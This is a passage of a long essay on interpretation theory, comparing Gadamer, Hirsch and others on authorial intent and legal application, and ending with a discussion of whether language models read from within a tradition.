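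Habermas has a similar difficulty. Anyone who says that other people's understanding is distorted needs some assurance that their own theory isn't, and psychoanalysts have never agreed about how the mind works. Nobody has held a discussion entirely free from compulsion, so nobody can check directly what people would agree on in one. His ideal of such a discussion is still a useful source of questions, and would lead a reader of the 1807 edition to ask who chose the passages and who had no say.

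Habermas is also asking about more than interpretation. A reader who compared the edition with a full Bible would discover the omissions, and could then establish exactly what Paul meant by his instruction to servants. Hirsch's standard could help her with both tasks, but not with the remaining question of whether anyone ought to obey the instruction. Gadamer makes answering that question part of understanding the text, so a distorted tradition threatens more of what he counts as understanding.

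### The objections that stand

Gadamer's critics are wrong to say that his account permits every reading. He can reject the reading of Juliet's "wherefore art thou Romeo?" as a question about where Romeo is, and he expects readers to give up assumptions that the text does not support. He also allows that inherited prejudices may be false, so the charge that he makes tradition infallible fails too.

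Gadamer still has no general answer to Hirsch's question about two readers who disagree at the same moment. When both readings fit the details, he can advise the readers to keep talking and to put their own assumptions at risk. This is sensible, but both may do so without either finding a reason to think the other wrong. Habermas's objection also stands, because if someone has tampered with the material that readers inherit, a reading may fit all of it and still be mistaken.

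In both cases it would help to know what the words conveyed before the present readers, or the people who misled them, influenced their meaning. That could be what the author meant or what the first readers understood, and these exchanges don't show which. Gadamer appeals to a fact of this kind when he speaks of the true Platonic context. If he admits such facts, he can keep most of his account of how people come to understand a text, but he would have to give up the claim that no interpretation of it is correct in itself, at least for questions about what the text originally meant.

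## Does applying a law still in force belong to understanding it?

A judge ruling on an execution by nitrogen must connect the punishments clause with a method its drafters had never heard of. On Hirsch's view, she first finds out what the clause means and then relates that meaning to the case. Gadamer thinks that relating a text to the interpreter's own situation, which he calls "application", is part of understanding the text rather than a separate, later step. His central example is a law still in force.

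In the eighteenth century, the German Pietist theologian J. J. Rambach divided the interpreter's skill into understanding a text, explaining it and applying it, as a preacher does in a sermon. The Romantics argued that understanding and explaining were one, since people explain a passage to themselves in order to understand it. Application then came to seem a separate task for preachers, and Gadamer wanted to make it part of understanding again.

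Gadamer was slow to see how useful law could be for this question. Glanert (2025) reports in *Hat Gadamer Recht?* that Gadamer's first draft of *Truth and Method* contained a single remark on legal interpretation. Gadamer added the section on it in the winter of 1958–59, largely in response to Betti.

### The judge and the legal historian

Betti thought that a legal historian reconstructs what a law originally meant, while a judge does this and then fits that meaning to the present.

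An English case shows what applying an old law to the present can involve. The Offences against the Person Act of 1861, which is still in force, punishes assaults that cause "actual bodily harm". Robert Ireland made silent telephone calls to three women, who developed psychiatric illnesses. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his conviction under the Act in 1997. Lord Steyn accepted that Victorian legislators would not have had psychiatric illness in mind, but he held that judges should read their words in light of current knowledge.

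Gadamer agrees with Betti that a judge needs to know a law's original meaning. But he says that she cannot treat the legislators' intentions, as recorded in parliamentary debate, as binding, because circumstances have changed and she has to decide afresh what the law requires. By contrast, Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German jurist of the nineteenth century, still treated legal interpretation as purely historical in 1840, as though the courts of the day simply followed a law's original meaning. Gadamer calls this a "legally untenable fiction" and credits the jurist Ernst Forsthoff with exposing it in a 1940 study. Forsthoff argued that purely legal reasons had forced lawyers to distinguish what a law once meant from what it means in current practice.

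Many American judges would reject Gadamer's account of their job. Originalists hold that judges must keep to the meaning the Constitution had when it was adopted, and *Interpretation, Critique, and Adjudication* finds a strong affinity between their views and Betti's. Glanert points out that originalists think politicians, not judges, should respond to changed circumstances. She counts six of the nine Supreme Court justices in November 2023 as originalists. Gadamer was therefore not describing what all judges try to do. If he was saying what they should do, he needed an argument about the proper powers of courts, which a theory of understanding cannot supply.

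Glanert concludes that Gadamer's model is German and does not apply in England or America, where judges have always made law as well as applied it. She notes that he had no legal training and relied on a few jurists steeped in German law. Her warning is useful, but the telephone case suggests she goes too far, since the English judges treated the Act of 1861 much as Gadamer says a judge should.

More surprisingly, Gadamer claims that the historian must do "the same reflection as the jurist". He argues that she cannot discover a law's original meaning without being aware of what has changed since, because her first expectation of what the words mean, like everyone's, comes from the present. For example, Article IV of the United States Constitution promises to protect the states against "domestic Violence". Most people today would think of violence in the home, but in 1787 the phrase meant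 riots and uprisings inside a state. A historian has to notice that the sense she automatically assumes is not the original one.

The example supports his point about how historians work but, as with the Roman *familia*, it does not show that the present meaning is part of what they find. The historian thinks about the modern sense of "domestic violence" to set it aside, and her finished account of Article IV need not mention husbands and wives.

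Gadamer also says that a law becomes concrete only in all its applications, so a legal historian cannot treat the earliest ones as settling its original meaning. He is partly right, because the first judges to apply a law may have misread it. But later judges may misread it too, and a historian who wants to know what "bodily harm" conveyed in 1861 does not have to trace how the phrase was applied up to 1997.

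Gadamer anticipates the objection that a law still in force is a special case. Nobody today has to obey the Babylonian laws of Hammurabi, for example, under which a builder was put to death if a house he had built badly collapsed and killed its owner. Gadamer answers that historians of such laws still have to think legally as well as historically. He is right that a scholar would have only a thin understanding of the rule if she never asked whether it covered a house that fell in an earthquake, although that question is about Babylonian houses and not her own.

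Betti could have accepted this much. According to Giuliani's *Rethinking Emilio Betti, the anti-Gadamer*, Betti too denied that anyone could study the law of the past without legal concepts. He and Gadamer disagreed about whether a historian who uses such concepts can reach an objective result.

### Aristotle's practical judgment

Gadamer takes his model of application from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle describes *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, as the kind of knowledge people use to work out what to do in a particular situation. It differs from mathematics, which deals with things that never change. It is more like a craft, since carpenters also have to apply what they know, but Gadamer stresses several differences between the two.

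A carpenter can settle the design of a table before starting work, because the table's purpose determines it, but people cannot fully determine what is right before the situation in which they must act. They can learn a craft and later forget it, but no adult can put off moral decisions until they have finished learning about right and wrong. Technical knowledge serves some limited purpose, whereas practical wisdom concerns how to live, so it requires thinking about the ends as well as the means.

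The difference that matters most for law appears when something does not go to plan. A carpenter who has run out of oak may use pine, and will probably think the table worse for it. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, retold an old story about a law in Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. A surgeon had opened a vein to treat a man who had collapsed there in a fit. A judge who lets the surgeon go is, in Gadamer's words, "finding the better law" rather than settling for an inferior version of it. Aristotle calls this kind of correction equity, and thinks it is necessary because laws are general and cannot cover all the details of what people do.

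Aristotle also says the judge should decide as the lawgiver would have if he had been present. Gadamer passes over this remark, which Hirsch could have quoted to support his view.

Another problem with the model is that a soldier deciding what courage requires of him is not interpreting a text, so there is no author or first reader whose understanding he could get wrong. Aristotle gives good reasons to think that applying a law takes judgment, but it does not follow that judges use the same judgment to find out what the law says.

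Gadamer is more convincing when he denies that legal scholars could ever perfect their doctrines so that every decision became "a mere act of subsumption". Subsumption means placing a case under a rule, as in "Theft is a crime, this is theft, so this is a crime." The conclusion follows automatically only once someone has decided that this is theft. In 1899 Germany's highest court held that tapping electricity was not theft, because the criminal code defined theft as taking a movable thing and electricity was not a thing. Parliament had to pass a special law. In 1921 the Dutch supreme court held that a dentist in The Hague who had tampered with his electricity meter had stolen electricity, because it was a "good", the word used in the Dutch code. The codes used slightly different words, but neither court could have reached its answer by logic alone.

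### When interpretation is possible

Gadamer denies that judges are free to make up the law, even if they add to it, and he sets out conditions that must hold for anyone to interpret a law.

One is that somebody has enacted the text in a form that is "irrevocable and binding". He seems to mean that the lawmakers cannot take their words back, or say they meant something else, whenever a case turns out badly for them. He presumably does not mean that a legislature can never repeal the text, since most laws can be repealed. People have to work out what such a text requires because they can't just ask for a new one.

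The judge must also be subject to the law like everyone else. A judge who fines people for speeding has to pay the same fine if she speeds, so she has a reason to care what the rule means.

Finally, no ruler may stand above the law. Gadamer quotes an old remark that an absolute ruler can override the ordinary rules of interpretation when explaining his own words. Such a ruler can do whatever seems just to him without having to interpret anything. In 1779, for example, Frederick the Great of Prussia became convinced that his judges had wronged a poor miller, whose noble neighbour had supposedly taken the mill's water for a carp pond. He overruled the judges and imprisoned several of them. Frederick sincerely wanted justice, but the judges had probably got the law right, and they were cleared under the next king.

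Gadamer says that interpreters regard themselves as "wholly bound by the meaning of the text", even where judges supplement the law. He compares judges with preachers, who also apply an authoritative text but have less power over it, because on his account a sermon adds nothing to the gospel, while a verdict can settle a point that the law left open.

Gadamer's conditions distinguish interpreting a law from issuing a new command. They would be hard for a permanent AI interpreter to meet, since nobody could overrule it. But a judge can satisfy all of them, and feel wholly bound by the text, and still misread the law. The conditions also don't settle whether the judge should be bound by what the legislators meant, what the public understood, or how later courts have interpreted the words.

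Gadamer adds that under the rule of law, any lawyer can in principle predict correctly what a judge will decide. Glanert replies that American law does not work like this. In 1973 the Supreme Court found a right to abortion in the Constitution, and in 2022 it held that there was none. A lawyer could have relied on the first decision for most of a career and given good advice until the Court reversed itself. Gadamer could reply that he only meant "in principle", but that would make his claim very hard to test.

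### Whether there must first be a meaning to apply

Intentionalists reply to Gadamer that nobody can apply a law unless it already means something. Suppose a hospital allows no visitors after eight, and two nurses disagree about whether to let in a patient's priest. If one of them thinks "visitors" does not include clergy, they disagree about what the rule means. If they are arguing about whether the ward clock is fast, they may understand the rule the same way, though their disagreement still affects how they apply it.

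The same is true of execution by nitrogen. Alabama's lawyers had predicted that Kenneth Smith would lose consciousness within seconds, but witnesses saw him shake and writhe for at least two minutes. A judge who learned this might change her mind about whether the punishment was cruel without changing her mind about what "cruel" means.

Leyh (1992), in *Legal Hermeneutics*, introduces an exchange between David Hoy and two intentionalists, Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels. Hoy argues that Gadamer's view better describes what judges do, because they always read a law through the decisions made since it was enacted. Knapp and Michaels argue that someone interpreting the word "equal" in the Fourteenth Amendment wants to know what its authors meant. They say the chief advantage of intentionalism over Gadamer's view is "that it is true", though they do not think it gives judges much practical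 help.

Hoy is right about what judges do, but not everything they do is interpretation. They sometimes follow an earlier decision that they say misread the law, because people have come to rely on that decision. Such judges apply the law in one way and understand it in another, which would be impossible if applying and understanding were the same act. Gadamer himself writes of a judge who is entitled to "supplement the original meaning", so he seems to assume there is an original meaning to supplement.

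Gadamer tries to answer this kind of objection with the example of an order. People who carry out orders to the letter can behave absurdly, so the words alone do not show what an order requires. He says that the test of understanding an order lies "solely in the understanding of the situation" and in how responsibly the recipient acts, not in the mind of the person who gave the order.

The charge of the Light Brigade in 1854 supports only half of this. Lord Raglan, watching the battle of Balaclava from a hill, ordered the British cavalry to stop the enemy carrying away "the guns". He meant captured guns that he could see the Russians removing. Lord Lucan, down in the valley, could not see them and thought the order referred to a Russian battery at the far end. The brigade charged the battery, and more than a hundred men died. As Gadamer would expect, the words did not settle which guns the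 order referred to, and Lucan had to interpret them from where he stood. But historians say that Lucan misunderstood the order, because Raglan meant different guns. They would say so even if charging the battery had been reasonable given what Lucan could see.

### Mootz's defence of Gadamer

The American legal scholar Francis Mootz denies that judges ever find a law's meaning before they apply it. In *Ugly American Hermeneutics*, Mootz (2010) discusses *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a handgun ban. Justice Antonin Scalia spent more than fifty pages on the original meaning of the Second Amendment, which protects the right "to keep and bear Arms", before turning to the ban itself. Mootz thinks it "utterly fantastic" to suppose that Scalia would have written the same pages without knowing what the case was about.

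He is surely right about that, but what prompts a question need not affect the answer. The case before Scalia explains why he asked about keeping guns at home for self-defence. It may also have tempted him to find the answer he wanted, as Mootz suspects. But Mootz also complains that Scalia had no good grammatical or historical reason to put off considering the amendment's opening words about a militia. If Scalia's history was bad, there must be something that better history would have got right.

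Mootz also points out that federal courts refuse to give advisory opinions, which are rulings on a point of law without a real dispute. He thinks this refusal would make no sense if judges could find a law's meaning without a case. But courts have other reasons to refuse, such as keeping judges out of politics, and Canada's Supreme Court does give advisory opinions. In 1998 it gave one on whether Quebec could lawfully leave the country on its own decision, although Quebec had not tried to.

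The exceptions in *Heller* give Mootz better evidence. Scalia wrote that the government could still keep guns from felons and the mentally ill, and out of schools and government buildings. Mootz objects that Scalia offered no historical support for these exceptions. If Mootz is right, the original meaning did not determine everything in the Court's opinion, and Scalia was using the kind of judgment he hoped to avoid.

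The legal scholar Lawrence Solum accommodates this by distinguishing interpretation, which recovers what the words conveyed when they became law, from construction, in which judges develop rules for deciding cases. *The Fixation Thesis* notes that even people who believe in a "living" constitution could accept that what the text communicates is fixed and hold that its legal content changes. Mootz finds this too simple. He observes that the scholar Jack Balkin accepted the distinction and then used construction to defend the right to abortion, which most originalists reject. If construction can lead to such different results, the fixed meaning may not constrain judges very much.

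That is a good reason not to expect too much from a fixed meaning, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Nobody could use construction to turn the "domestic Violence" of Article IV into a promise about violence in the home without changing what the clause is about. Mootz (2017), in *Getting Over the Originalist Fixation*, goes further and argues that the idea of fixed meaning is false because it misrepresents how people experience meaning, which is as the result of interpreting. People may well experience it that way, but that doesn't show that meaning isn't fixed, just as seeing the sun appear to go round the earth doesn't show that it does.

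### What belongs to understanding and what to the judge's job

Part of Gadamer's claim survives these objections. Someone who could recite the punishments clause, but could not say of any punishment whether it is the sort the clause forbids, would not understand it. To understand a rule, people must be able to apply it to some cases, at least in imagination. Trying it on a new case can also show them that they understood it less well than they thought.

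But the cases need not come from the reader's own time, and the reader need not accept the rule. A historian can ask how the clause would have applied to the pillory in 1791, and a foreign lawyer can work out what it requires of Alabama without being bound by it. Gadamer allows for this when he says that a person can understand an order and refuse to obey it, and that a historian can understand one by imagining herself in the recipient's place. So relating a law to the present and deciding under its authority what will happen to a prisoner are parts of the judge's job, and a person can understand the law without doing either.

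This division is hardest to apply when a judge cannot tell whether she is working out what a law already meant or adding to it. The Dutch judges who convicted the dentist could have described their decision either way. The correct description depends on whether the legislators' word "good" could already have covered electricity, even if none of them had thought of it.

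## Can authors mean something for cases they never imagined?

An intentionalist who thinks the Dutch legislators had already covered electricity has to explain how they could mean something they never thought about. In 1967 Hirsch had a partial explanation, which was that an author wills a type and not a list of instances, but he also held that later applications of a text belong to its significance rather than its meaning.

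These two claims are hard to reconcile when the text is a law. Beale (1999) recalls in *Questions of Authorial Intent, Epistemology, and Presuppositions* that Hirsch defended his example of the hovering cars by saying that the idea of a law includes *mutatis mutandis*, Latin for "with the necessary changes". If so, a police officer who stops a hovering car for ignoring a red light is carrying out what the lawmakers meant, and it seems odd to call that mere significance.

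### Hirsch's revision of 1984

In "Meaning and Significance Reinterpreted" (Critical Inquiry, 1984), Hirsch changed his mind about applications. He had once written that "there is no magic land of meanings outside human consciousness", but now thought this was true only of human consciousness as a whole, past, present and future. Speakers know their attention and knowledge are limited, and they intend their meanings to reach beyond those limits. For example, someone who writes "Keep away from children" on a medicine cupboard means to protect children who have not been born yet.

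One of Hirsch's examples is Shakespeare's sonnet 55, which begins "Not marble nor the gilded monuments" and promises that the person it praises will live on in the poem. Suppose two readers each apply it to the person they love. Hirsch had earlier counted such applications as significance, but he now thought they belonged to the poem's meaning, which was the same for both readers because it covered many examples. James Battersby and James Phelan, who criticised Hirsch's essay in Critical Inquiry (1986), compare this to the concept of a bicycle, which covers both a three-speed and a ten-speed. Many responses to the poem still count as significance. If a woman can't bear the sonnet because her former husband recited it at their wedding, her dislike isn't part of the poem's meaning, because it isn't an example of anything Shakespeare was writing about.

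Hirsch also needed a rule for which later applications count as part of the meaning, and Weinsheimer's *History and the Future of Meaning* quotes the two grounds he gave. First, an application counts if it falls under the author's original concept "in the way that a concept subsumes examples", even if the author could not have known about it. Marble, in the sonnet, is an example of something that lasts a long time but not forever, so a modern reader may think of other examples. Second, Hirsch let readers adjust the concept itself a little, because people speak provisionally. He thought a meaning could stay the same despite "a small revision in mental content" but not a big one, and that people judge case by case whether two contents are close enough.

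A New York trial of 1818 shows how hard that judgment can be. State law required "fish oil" to be inspected, and a merchant refused to pay for the inspection of his whale oil because whales are not fish. Most New Yorkers thought they were. Suppose the legislators thought so too. If they meant real fish, whatever those turned out to be, the merchant was only correcting their false belief about what the law covered. If they meant whatever most people called fish, leaving out whales would be a big revision. To apply Hirsch's rule, the jury would have had to know which idea mattered more to the legislators, who may never have considered the question. The jury decided that whale oil was fish oil, and the legislature soon changed the law.

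Battersby and Phelan objected that a literary work resembles "a red Schwinn three-speed with a blue seat and two flat tires" more than the concept of a bicycle. They thought that something so particular is already an example and cannot have further examples. Hirsch replied that they were reviving a doctrine of the New Critics, Wimsatt and Beardsley's school, that nobody can separate a poem's idea from its particular form. He preferred the view of the Elizabethan poet Sir Philip Sidney that literature provides the general idea and the example together. Battersby and Phelan may be right about many poems, but their objection is weaker for laws, because legislators usually want a general concept that covers many cases.

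Michael Leddy, another critic in the same issue, noticed that Hirsch seemed unsure whether he had revised his theory or replaced it. Hirsch called it a "revision" at the start of the essay and "a new and different theory" near the end. The difference matters because in 1967 he had wanted a standard that did not vary with later readers' opinions, but later readers have to judge whether a revision is small.

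### The letter and the spirit

Hirsch goes further in *Transhistorical Intentions and the Persistence of Allegory* (1994), where he asks how a meaning can change and deepen yet stay in some sense the same. People who write for other times and occasions, especially in law, literature and religion, almost always intend more than they literally have in mind, he says. For example, Augustine justified his allegorical reading of Genesis by supposing that Moses, its traditional author, had intended readers to find truths in it that Moses himself could not have known.

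Hirsch still thought that scholars who want knowledge must take the author's intention as their norm, so he had to set a limit. As Beale summarises it, interpretation should go beyond the author's letter but never exceed the author's spirit. Someone who reads "In case of fire, do not use the lift" and takes the stairs after an earthquake does this. The limit is harder to apply when the authors had several purposes, or when nobody knows their purpose.

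Woods reports in *How Do We Know That We Have the Author's Intended Meaning?* that Hirsch also used the United States Constitution as an example. Against Hirsch, Woods cites the American judge Robert Bork, who argued that the drafters would not have included an amendment procedure unless they expected the meaning to stay fixed. But Hirsch could agree that changing the meaning requires an amendment and still deny that every new application changes the meaning. The Constitution lets Congress raise "Armies", and the army bought aeroplanes without an amendment. Bork's argument would not apply to the founding text of a permanent AI interpreter, since nobody could amend that text.

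The revised theory is also more favorable to Justice Brennan than Public Discourse was, because by 1984 Hirsch counted some of what the words mean "in our time" as part of their meaning. But Brennan, who rejected "any static meaning" the Constitution might have had in a world now "dead and gone", would still have had to show that his own applications fell under the drafters' concepts.

### What still divides Hirsch from Gadamer

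Weinsheimer, who later helped revise the English translation of *Truth and Method*, argues that Hirsch had conceded a great deal by agreeing with Gadamer that application belongs to meaning and by greatly reducing the author's role in deciding which interpretations are valid. But Gadamer still holds that applying a text to a situation unlike those its author envisaged necessarily changes its meaning, while Hirsch holds that the meaning can stay the same.

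Weinsheimer agrees with much of Hirsch's new theory but thinks it has an awkward consequence. If marble is only an example of a concept, steel would serve as well, and Shakespeare might have done better to state the concept. To treat marble as an example, a reader has to ignore whatever distinguishes it from steel, such as its use for tombs. Weinsheimer connects this with Kant's distinction between placing a particular thing under a concept we already have and starting from the thing to look for a concept. He thinks Gadamer's reading of Kant anticipated Hirsch's new theory and avoids its bad consequences. For Gadamer, a judge who decides a new case adds to the concept she applies.

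Weinsheimer is right that steel would spoil the poem, but judges have to ignore most of the particulars of a case. It made no difference, for example, that the man who tampered with his meter was a dentist. Weinsheimer's objection therefore gives little reason to think that a law's meaning must change whenever a judge applies it.

Hirsch and Gadamer would disagree most clearly about a long series of small changes. Suppose each generation of the family that owns the 1920 cake recipe makes one substitution. One cook replaces the butter with margarine, another leaves out the eggs because of an allergy, and a third uses oats instead of flour. Each change is small, but the family is now baking oat biscuits. Under Hirsch's rule, the last cook should compare her version with what the first cook meant, and she would find a big revision. Gadamer could object if the instructions no longer made sense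 together, but he denies that the recipe has an original meaning, separate from its later uses, that could settle the matter.

So Gadamer and Hirsch still disagree about whether every later application must be judged by the original meaning, however many other applications have come in between. Beale gives a reason to side with Hirsch: nobody can tell whether a meaning has been extended without some idea of what it was before. Gadamer could accept this as a point about history and still deny that the earlier meaning is decisive.

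### Whether interpreters have a choice

Hirsch thought that readers choose to make the author's meaning their norm. Strict intentionalists deny that readers have this choice, because they think interpreting a text is the same thing as looking for what its author meant. Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued this in "Against Theory" (1982). They imagine someone who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" traced in the sand on a beach. A wave then washes up and leaves the second stanza below the first. She may suspect a trick, or wonder whether the sea is alive and writes poetry. But Knapp and Michaels say that if she decides the waves made the marks by accident, she must conclude that the marks only look like words.

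The legal philosopher Larry Alexander agrees. In *Telepathic law*, he describes a text as a code that its author chose to convey an idea. Readers cannot tell from the marks alone which code it is. What looks like American English might be a Martian language that uses the spaces between the marks as letters. If a banker says "Meet me at the bank", a listener who imagines that a fly fisherman said it is imagining a different text. Alexander calls this re-authoring and compares it to cutting letters out of a magazine to make a ransom note.

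People can often see what a writer means by reading the sentence, just as they can often see what a tennis player intends by watching the shot. An obvious objection is that nobody can look inside an author's head. *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition* answers that this relies on a "bad picture" of intention, in which the intention is in one place and the work is in another.

That is a fair answer, but the beach story proves less than Knapp and Michaels think. It may show that marks are words only if they have an author, but not that every question about what the words mean is a question about what that author meant. In a Monty Python sketch, a Hungarian who wants matches uses a faulty phrase book and tells an English tobacconist, "My hovercraft is full of eels." The tobacconist can work out what he means and still know that the English sentence is about eels. Alexander himself says this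 part of the debate ends in stalemate, because his opponents ask who gave him the authority to define "interpretation".

Alexander has another argument that applies only to law. He thinks that if Congress has the authority to make statutes, a statute lays down the rules Congress meant to lay down. A judge who gives the words a different meaning enforces a rule that nobody with authority has made. His opponents reply that Congress has the authority to enact a text, but not to determine what it means.

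This reply is more reasonable than it may sound. People bound by a law, like the thief who faced 39 stripes, can go only by what its words convey. The Roman historian Suetonius wrote that the emperor Caligula posted a tax law in tiny letters in a cramped place so that nobody could copy it. A law whose meaning nobody could gather from its words would be no better. Alexander's argument still shows why judges should care what legislators were trying to do.

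### When the authors disagree

Laws usually have many authors, who may not all mean the same thing. Suppose three neighbours vote unanimously for the rule "No large vehicles on the shared drive". Ada is worried about the paving and means heavy vehicles. Ben doesn't want anything to block his light, so he means tall ones. Cora needs to get out of her gate and means long ones. Three vehicles then arrive: a lorry that is heavy and tall but not long, a camper van that is tall and long but not heavy, and a trailer that is heavy and long but not tall.

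| Vehicle | What Ada meant | What Ben meant | What Cora meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel lorry | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Camper van | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Brick trailer | Banned | Allowed | Banned |

If the neighbours count votes on each vehicle, they ban all three by two to one. But none of them meant a rule that bans all three, and Ada, who owns the camper van, would have voted against one. If they ban only what everyone meant to ban, all three vehicles can stay, which nobody meant either. They could follow whoever drafted the rule, but if Ben drafted it, the others never agreed to a ban on tall vehicles. Watching them vote on the rule would not help, because they all raised their hands for the same words.

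The punishments clause had far more authors. Members of both houses of Congress voted for it, and eleven state legislatures had approved it by December 1791, leaving little record of their reasons. Earlier debates about the Constitution suggest that people had different worries. Abraham Holmes of Massachusetts had warned that Congress might invent cruel punishments for convicted criminals, and Patrick Henry of Virginia had feared that it would allow officials to torture people into confessing. Legislators who shared only one of these worries could still vote for the same words.

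A strict intentionalist can say that legislators make law only to the extent that they agree. This view is consistent, but it might leave many laws with little content. A more promising reply is that most legislators have no special meaning in mind. Few read every line of a long bill, and they may intend to enact whatever its words would convey to a competent reader. But an intentionalist who gives this reply will end up looking for public meaning.

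### What the public would have understood

Many originalists have made the same move. In June 1986, a few months before he joined the Supreme Court, Antonin Scalia urged them to call their doctrine one of original meaning instead of original intent. Fallon (2021), in *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning*, finds two definitions of this meaning in their work. Some define it as what literate and informed people actually understood when a provision became law, and others as what a reasonable person who knew the public facts would have understood. That reasonable person need not have existed, and two scholars Fallon quotes describe him as "artificially constructed by lawyers".

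Readers who go by public meaning don't have to combine different people's intentions. A visitor who sees the neighbours' sign doesn't need to know about Ada's paving or Ben's windows. She will probably think the gravel lorry is large, though she may hesitate over the camper van. The philosopher Scott Soames also thinks that, in principle, readers can interpret a legislature's laws despite its many members, because they can work out what it has laid down from publicly available facts. *Meanings, Speech Acts, and Illocutionary Contents* (2023) bases this project on ordinary uses of language, and treats the changes judges sometimes make when they apply a law as a further question.

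Fallon, a Harvard law professor, doubts the comparison with ordinary conversation, where people rely on knowing who is speaking. If a friend says "Let's meet at our usual spot at the usual time", you know where and when to go, but a stranger who overhears does not. A constitutional provision usually has no single speaker. Its authors may have meant different things and made different assumptions about how the public would understand them, so a reasonable reader has much less information about what was meant.

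Fallon accepts that constitutional provisions have uncontroversial "minimal meanings". When the Constitution gives each state two senators, "two" means two. But people of the founding generation often disagreed about what a provision meant. Historians can find out who believed what, and Fallon thinks that in these cases there is no further fact about what the public as a whole understood. He therefore thinks originalists cannot explain what their historical evidence is supposed to be evidence of, however good that evidence is.

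Disagreement alone does not prove this. If a few farmers in 1791 thought "excessive bail" referred to large bundles of hay, they were wrong, and the phrase still had a public meaning. Fallon's objection is much stronger when informed readers were divided. Suppose half took "unusual" to mean rare and half took it to mean contrary to long custom. Lawyers could then construct a reasonable person who held either view, and no fact about the public would show which lawyers were right.

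Some evidence also suggests that the clause puzzled its first readers. During the House debate of August 1789, William Smith of South Carolina objected to the words "cruel and unusual punishments" as too indefinite. But people can share an indefinite meaning. Readers in 1791 could all have understood that the clause forbade cruelty, even if they disagreed about which punishments were cruel.

### The principle and the expected results

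The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1931–2013) thought that drafters could enact a principle and be wrong about what it requires. The First Congress evidently did not expect the punishments clause to rule out whipping, because it prescribed whipping in the statute of 1790. Dworkin took this to show only what its members believed about whipping. They had proposed a ban on cruel punishments, and a punishment may be cruel even if the people who ban cruelty do not realise it. If they had wanted to forbid only what their contemporaries considered cruel, they could have written that.

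Scalia replied that the clause refers to what society considered cruel when it was adopted. Otherwise, he argued, it would not protect against a more brutal future generation. But on Dworkin's view the clause does not depend on what any generation believes, so floggings would still be cruel even if the public came to enjoy them. Scalia's worry is more convincing if it is about judges, because they can only apply the principle by using their own beliefs about cruelty, and future judges might be brutal too.

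Whipping is a harder case for intentionalists than execution by nitrogen. Nobody in 1791 had an opinion about executing people with nitrogen, so a judge can decide that it falls under the drafters' concept of cruelty without contradicting them. But a judge who forbids whipping has to say that the drafters misapplied their own concept. Hirsch's 1984 rule allows a small revision to what they had in mind, but rejecting a punishment they had prescribed may not be a small revision.

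Much depends on how generally she describes what the drafters meant:

- They may have meant to forbid particular tortures they had heard of, such as the rack. A ruling against whipping would then depart from the clause, and so would any ruling against nitrogen.
- They may have meant to forbid whatever people in 1791 regarded as cruel and unusual. A ruling against whipping would probably still be a departure. A judge could rule against nitrogen if she had good reason to think that people at the time would have regarded such a death as cruel and unusual.
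- They may have meant to forbid whatever really is cruel and unusual. A ruling against whipping could then be faithful, and a judge who allowed it just because Congress did in 1790 might be the one departing from the clause.

More evidence about the drafters may not settle which description is right. Someone who votes to ban cruelty and is sure that whipping isn't cruel has no need to decide whether the ban or that belief should prevail if they conflict. Dworkin concluded that judges have to choose between such descriptions partly on political grounds, such as how much power courts ought to have. If so, two judges could truthfully say they were following what the drafters meant and still give opposite rulings. This is a serious problem for strict intentionalists, because a rule to follow what the drafters meant doesn't specify which of their intentions to follow.

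The history still provides some guidance. The drafters chose general words instead of a list of tortures, so the narrowest description of what they meant is unlikely to be right. They also had some warning that those words might reach further than they expected, because Livermore raised the case of whipping. Nobody then changed the wording to protect whipping, and the House adopted the clause by a considerable majority. Some members may have thought he was wrong about what the words could cover, and others may have been willing to take the risk.

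## Do present AI systems read from within a tradition, and can they recover an author's meaning?

Gadamer and Hirsch wrote about human readers. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to read differently. Its developers train it first to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of existing writing, and then to give answers that people rate as good. In under a minute, it can list the possible senses of "unusual" in 1791 or draft a judicial opinion on whipping. Gadamer's theory raises the question of whether such a system reads from within a tradition, and Hirsch's, whether it can find out what an author meant.

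### What models may lack

Phillip Pinell drew on Gadamer in 2024 to argue that language models, however fluent, have not acquired natural language. According to Razeghi's *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), Pinell thinks they lack grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition.

The point about the world is the most intuitive. Unlike a child, who learns the word "hot" near a stove, a model learns it from sentences about stoves. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* similarly distinguishes a remark's context, which in the broad sense includes the world that people live in, from its "co-text", which is only the surrounding text. A model converts this co-text into numerical relationships. The paper blames much of the confusion about whether models understand language on a failure to distinguish context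 from co-text.

A reader can learn a surprising amount from co-text alone. In the 1940s the American classicist Alice Kober worked out that words in Linear B changed their endings in regular ways, although she could not read any of them. But Ventris also needed some connection to the world. He guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns, and the drawing of the tripod later supported him. A model has far more co-text than Kober had, including many descriptions of pain by people who had felt it, so it resembles a historian of flogging who has never been flogged. But the historian has felt other pain, so the comparison only partly supports the case for the model.

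Pinell comes close to assuming his conclusion when he lists genuine understanding as a separate thing models lack. An ordinary sign of understanding a rule is being able to apply it to new cases, and models do this routinely. Gadamer asks for more, because he thinks a reader who understands a text lets it challenge her own opinions. Whether a model has opinions for a text to challenge is partly a question about how it behaves, which experiments can help answer.

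Models already take part in the conversations of a community of discourse, and people repeat and dispute what they write, but the models bear no responsibility for it. A lawyer who misreads a statute may have to answer to her client and her profession, while a chatbot that does the same loses nothing. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) accepts that critics may object to treating a model as an accountable speaker, but argues that people can study how a model's position affects a conversation without deciding whether the model is a speaker.

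### Carrying a tradition and belonging to one

Pinell's claim about tradition is the hardest to defend, since almost everything in a model comes from what people wrote. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) calls a model's training data a "distorted analogue" of the historical consciousness Gadamer described. On this view, the model does interpret through a horizon, but one made of statistical regularities instead of lived experience, and shaped most by the languages and groups with the most text in the training data. *From Bias to Positionality* likewise argues that models speak from somewhere in particular, which it describes as a somewhere "that has forgotten its address". That position depends on the training texts, the people who rated the model's answers, the company's specifications and the deployer's instructions.

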